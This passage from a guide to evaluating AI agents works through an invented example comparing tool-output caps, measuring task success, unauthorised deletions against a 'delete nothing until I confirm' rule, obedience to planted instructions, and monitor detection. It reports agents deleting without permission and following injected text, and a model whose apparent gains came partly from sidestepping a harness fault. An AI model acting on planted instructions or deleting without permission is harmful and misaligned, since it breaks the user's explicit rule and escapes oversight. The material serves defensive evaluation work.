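All numbers in this example are invented. A company tests its agent with no cap on tool outputs, a cap of 25,000 tokens and a cap of 5,000. Each of 50 tasks includes a 60,000-token tool output and the rule "delete nothing until I confirm". When an output exceeds the cap, the harness keeps equal parts of its beginning and end and saves the full output to a file. Each task is run twice with the line the agent needs at each of three positions, which makes 300 runs per setting. Another 300 runs per setting contain a planted instruction. The monitor reads the same shortened outputs as the agent.

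| Measure | No cap | 25,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 234 of 300 (78%) | 249 of 300 (83%) | 216 of 300 (72%) |
| Finished runs that broke the rule | 28 of 234 (12%) | 10 of 249 (4.0%) | 9 of 216 (4.2%) |
| Planted instructions followed | 24 of 300 (8%) | 18 of 300 (6%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Harmful transcripts detected | 154 of 200 (77%) | 176 of 200 (88%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |
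| False alarms | 10 of 500 (2.0%) | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 7 of 500 (1.4%) |

The middle cap does better on task success and detection, but worse than the low cap on injection. The two caps are tied on broken rules, and 500 harmless transcripts are too few to tell any of the false alarm rates apart.

The company can draw these conclusions more firmly because it tested the same transcripts under each cap. Of the 200 harmful transcripts, the monitor caught 17 under the middle cap but not the low one, and 3 under the low cap but not the middle one. The paired interval for this 7-point difference is 2.7 to 11.3 points. If the company had used different transcripts for each cap, the interval would have been −0.1 to 14.1, which includes zero. The middle cap's 11-point lead in task success has an interval of about 5 to 17, and its 4-point deficit on injection has an interval of about 1 to 7. The differences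 in detection and task success pass Holm's correction, but the injection difference does not, so the low cap's advantage there is tentative.

Task success was 5 points higher with the middle cap than with no cap, but the interval runs from −1 to 11 points, so the company cannot conclude either that the cap helps or that the two are equivalent. To show equivalence, it would have had to set a margin in advance, such as 3 points either way, and the whole interval would have had to fall within it.

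The results by position explain the main trade-off:

| Position of the needed line | Success, no cap | Success, 25,000 tokens | Success, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1,000 (both caps keep it) | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Token 10,000 (only the 25,000 cap keeps it) | 76% | 87% | 66% |
| Token 30,000 (both caps remove it) | 79% | 74% | 64% |

Most of the harm from the low cap occurs when the needed line is at token 10,000, because the low cap removes that text and the middle cap keeps it. A planted instruction at that position would also reach the agent under the middle cap but not under the low one. The trial placed the needed line at each of the three positions equally often. If the company's logs show that the line is near the start 90% of the time and at each of the other positions 5% of the time, the middle cap's lead shrinks from 11 points to about 3.

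To choose between the two caps, the company has to estimate how common each problem is and what it costs. Suppose 100,000 runs include 500 with planted text and 100 in which the agent does harm. With the trial's equal mix of positions, the low cap would prevent 20 followed injections, but it would cause 11,000 more failed tasks and let the monitor miss 7 more harmful runs. At \$2 for each failed task, the choice depends on the other two costs:

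| Cost of one followed injection | Cost of one missed harmful run | Extra cost of the 25,000 cap | Extra cost of the 5,000 cap | Cheaper cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$1,000 | \$20,000 | \$29,000 | 25,000 |
| \$10,000 | \$10,000 | \$200,000 | \$92,000 | 5,000 |
| \$10,000 | \$50,000 | \$200,000 | \$372,000 | 25,000 |

The result in the second row is uncertain. If the true difference in injection success is 1 point, the low end of its interval, the low cap prevents only 5 injections. Preventing them saves \$50,000, so the middle cap becomes the cheaper choice.

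The company could also use the low cap for web pages and email, where strangers can plant text, and the middle cap for its own logs. This combination is a fourth setting and needs its own runs. None of the three caps solves the deletion problem. Breaking the rule in 4% of finished runs is too frequent for an action nobody can undo, so the harness should require the user's approval for deletions whichever cap the company picks.

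### Results that mislead

A run can count as a task success even if the agent broke a rule. In the example, task success is 6 points higher with no cap than with the low cap. But the agent finished the task and kept the rule in 206 runs with no cap and 207 with the low cap, so the extra successes are runs in which it deleted something without permission.

A monitor may detect more harmful runs simply because it flags more runs overall. Suppose a new monitor prompt raises detection under the low cap from 81% to 88%, but false alarms rise from 1.4% to 5%. In the same 100,000 runs, the monitor would catch 7 more harmful ones and raise about 3,600 more false alarms, over 500 for each additional harmful run caught. For a fair comparison, the evaluator sets both versions to the same false alarm rate on harmless transcripts and then compares their detection rates.

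Some published confidence intervals are also too narrow. According to Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide, and many small differences between caps would no longer be distinguishable from noise.

Results often do not carry over to a new model. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test in which a newer Claude model seemed much better than its predecessor. The transcripts showed that the newer model habitually added LIMIT, a command that restricts how many rows a database returns, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared after an engineer repaired the fault. A model with that habit also produces smaller tool outputs,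 so a cap would affect it less often than its predecessor. Monitors also differ from one another, as Xu's tests on long sessions showed.

### When to run the trial again

Not every change requires a full trial. Stored transcripts let the operator test a new monitor without running the agent again.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New agent model or reasoning setting | All five measures |
| New monitor model, prompt or threshold | Detection and false alarms, on stored transcripts |
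| New harness version, cap or compaction setting | The check that the cap applies, then all five measures |
| New tool, or a tool whose outputs have grown | All five measures, on tasks that use that tool |
| New source of outside text, or a new injection filter | Injection success and task success |
| An incident or a near miss | A new test case based on it, under every cap |

Models can change without an announcement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, or change its configuration in ways that average scores do not reveal. NIST (2026) lists tracking such drift as one reason to monitor AI systems after deployment. An operator can rerun a fixed set of 50 tasks every week, which would expose a large drop in performance but not a rule violation that occurs once in 200 runs.

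A rise in the share of calls that the cap shortens, visible in the harness's size records, is another warning sign. If the share was 0.8% when the operator chose the cap and is now 3%, the agent is working from shortened outputs almost four times as often, and the tasks in the original trial may no longer resemble its work.
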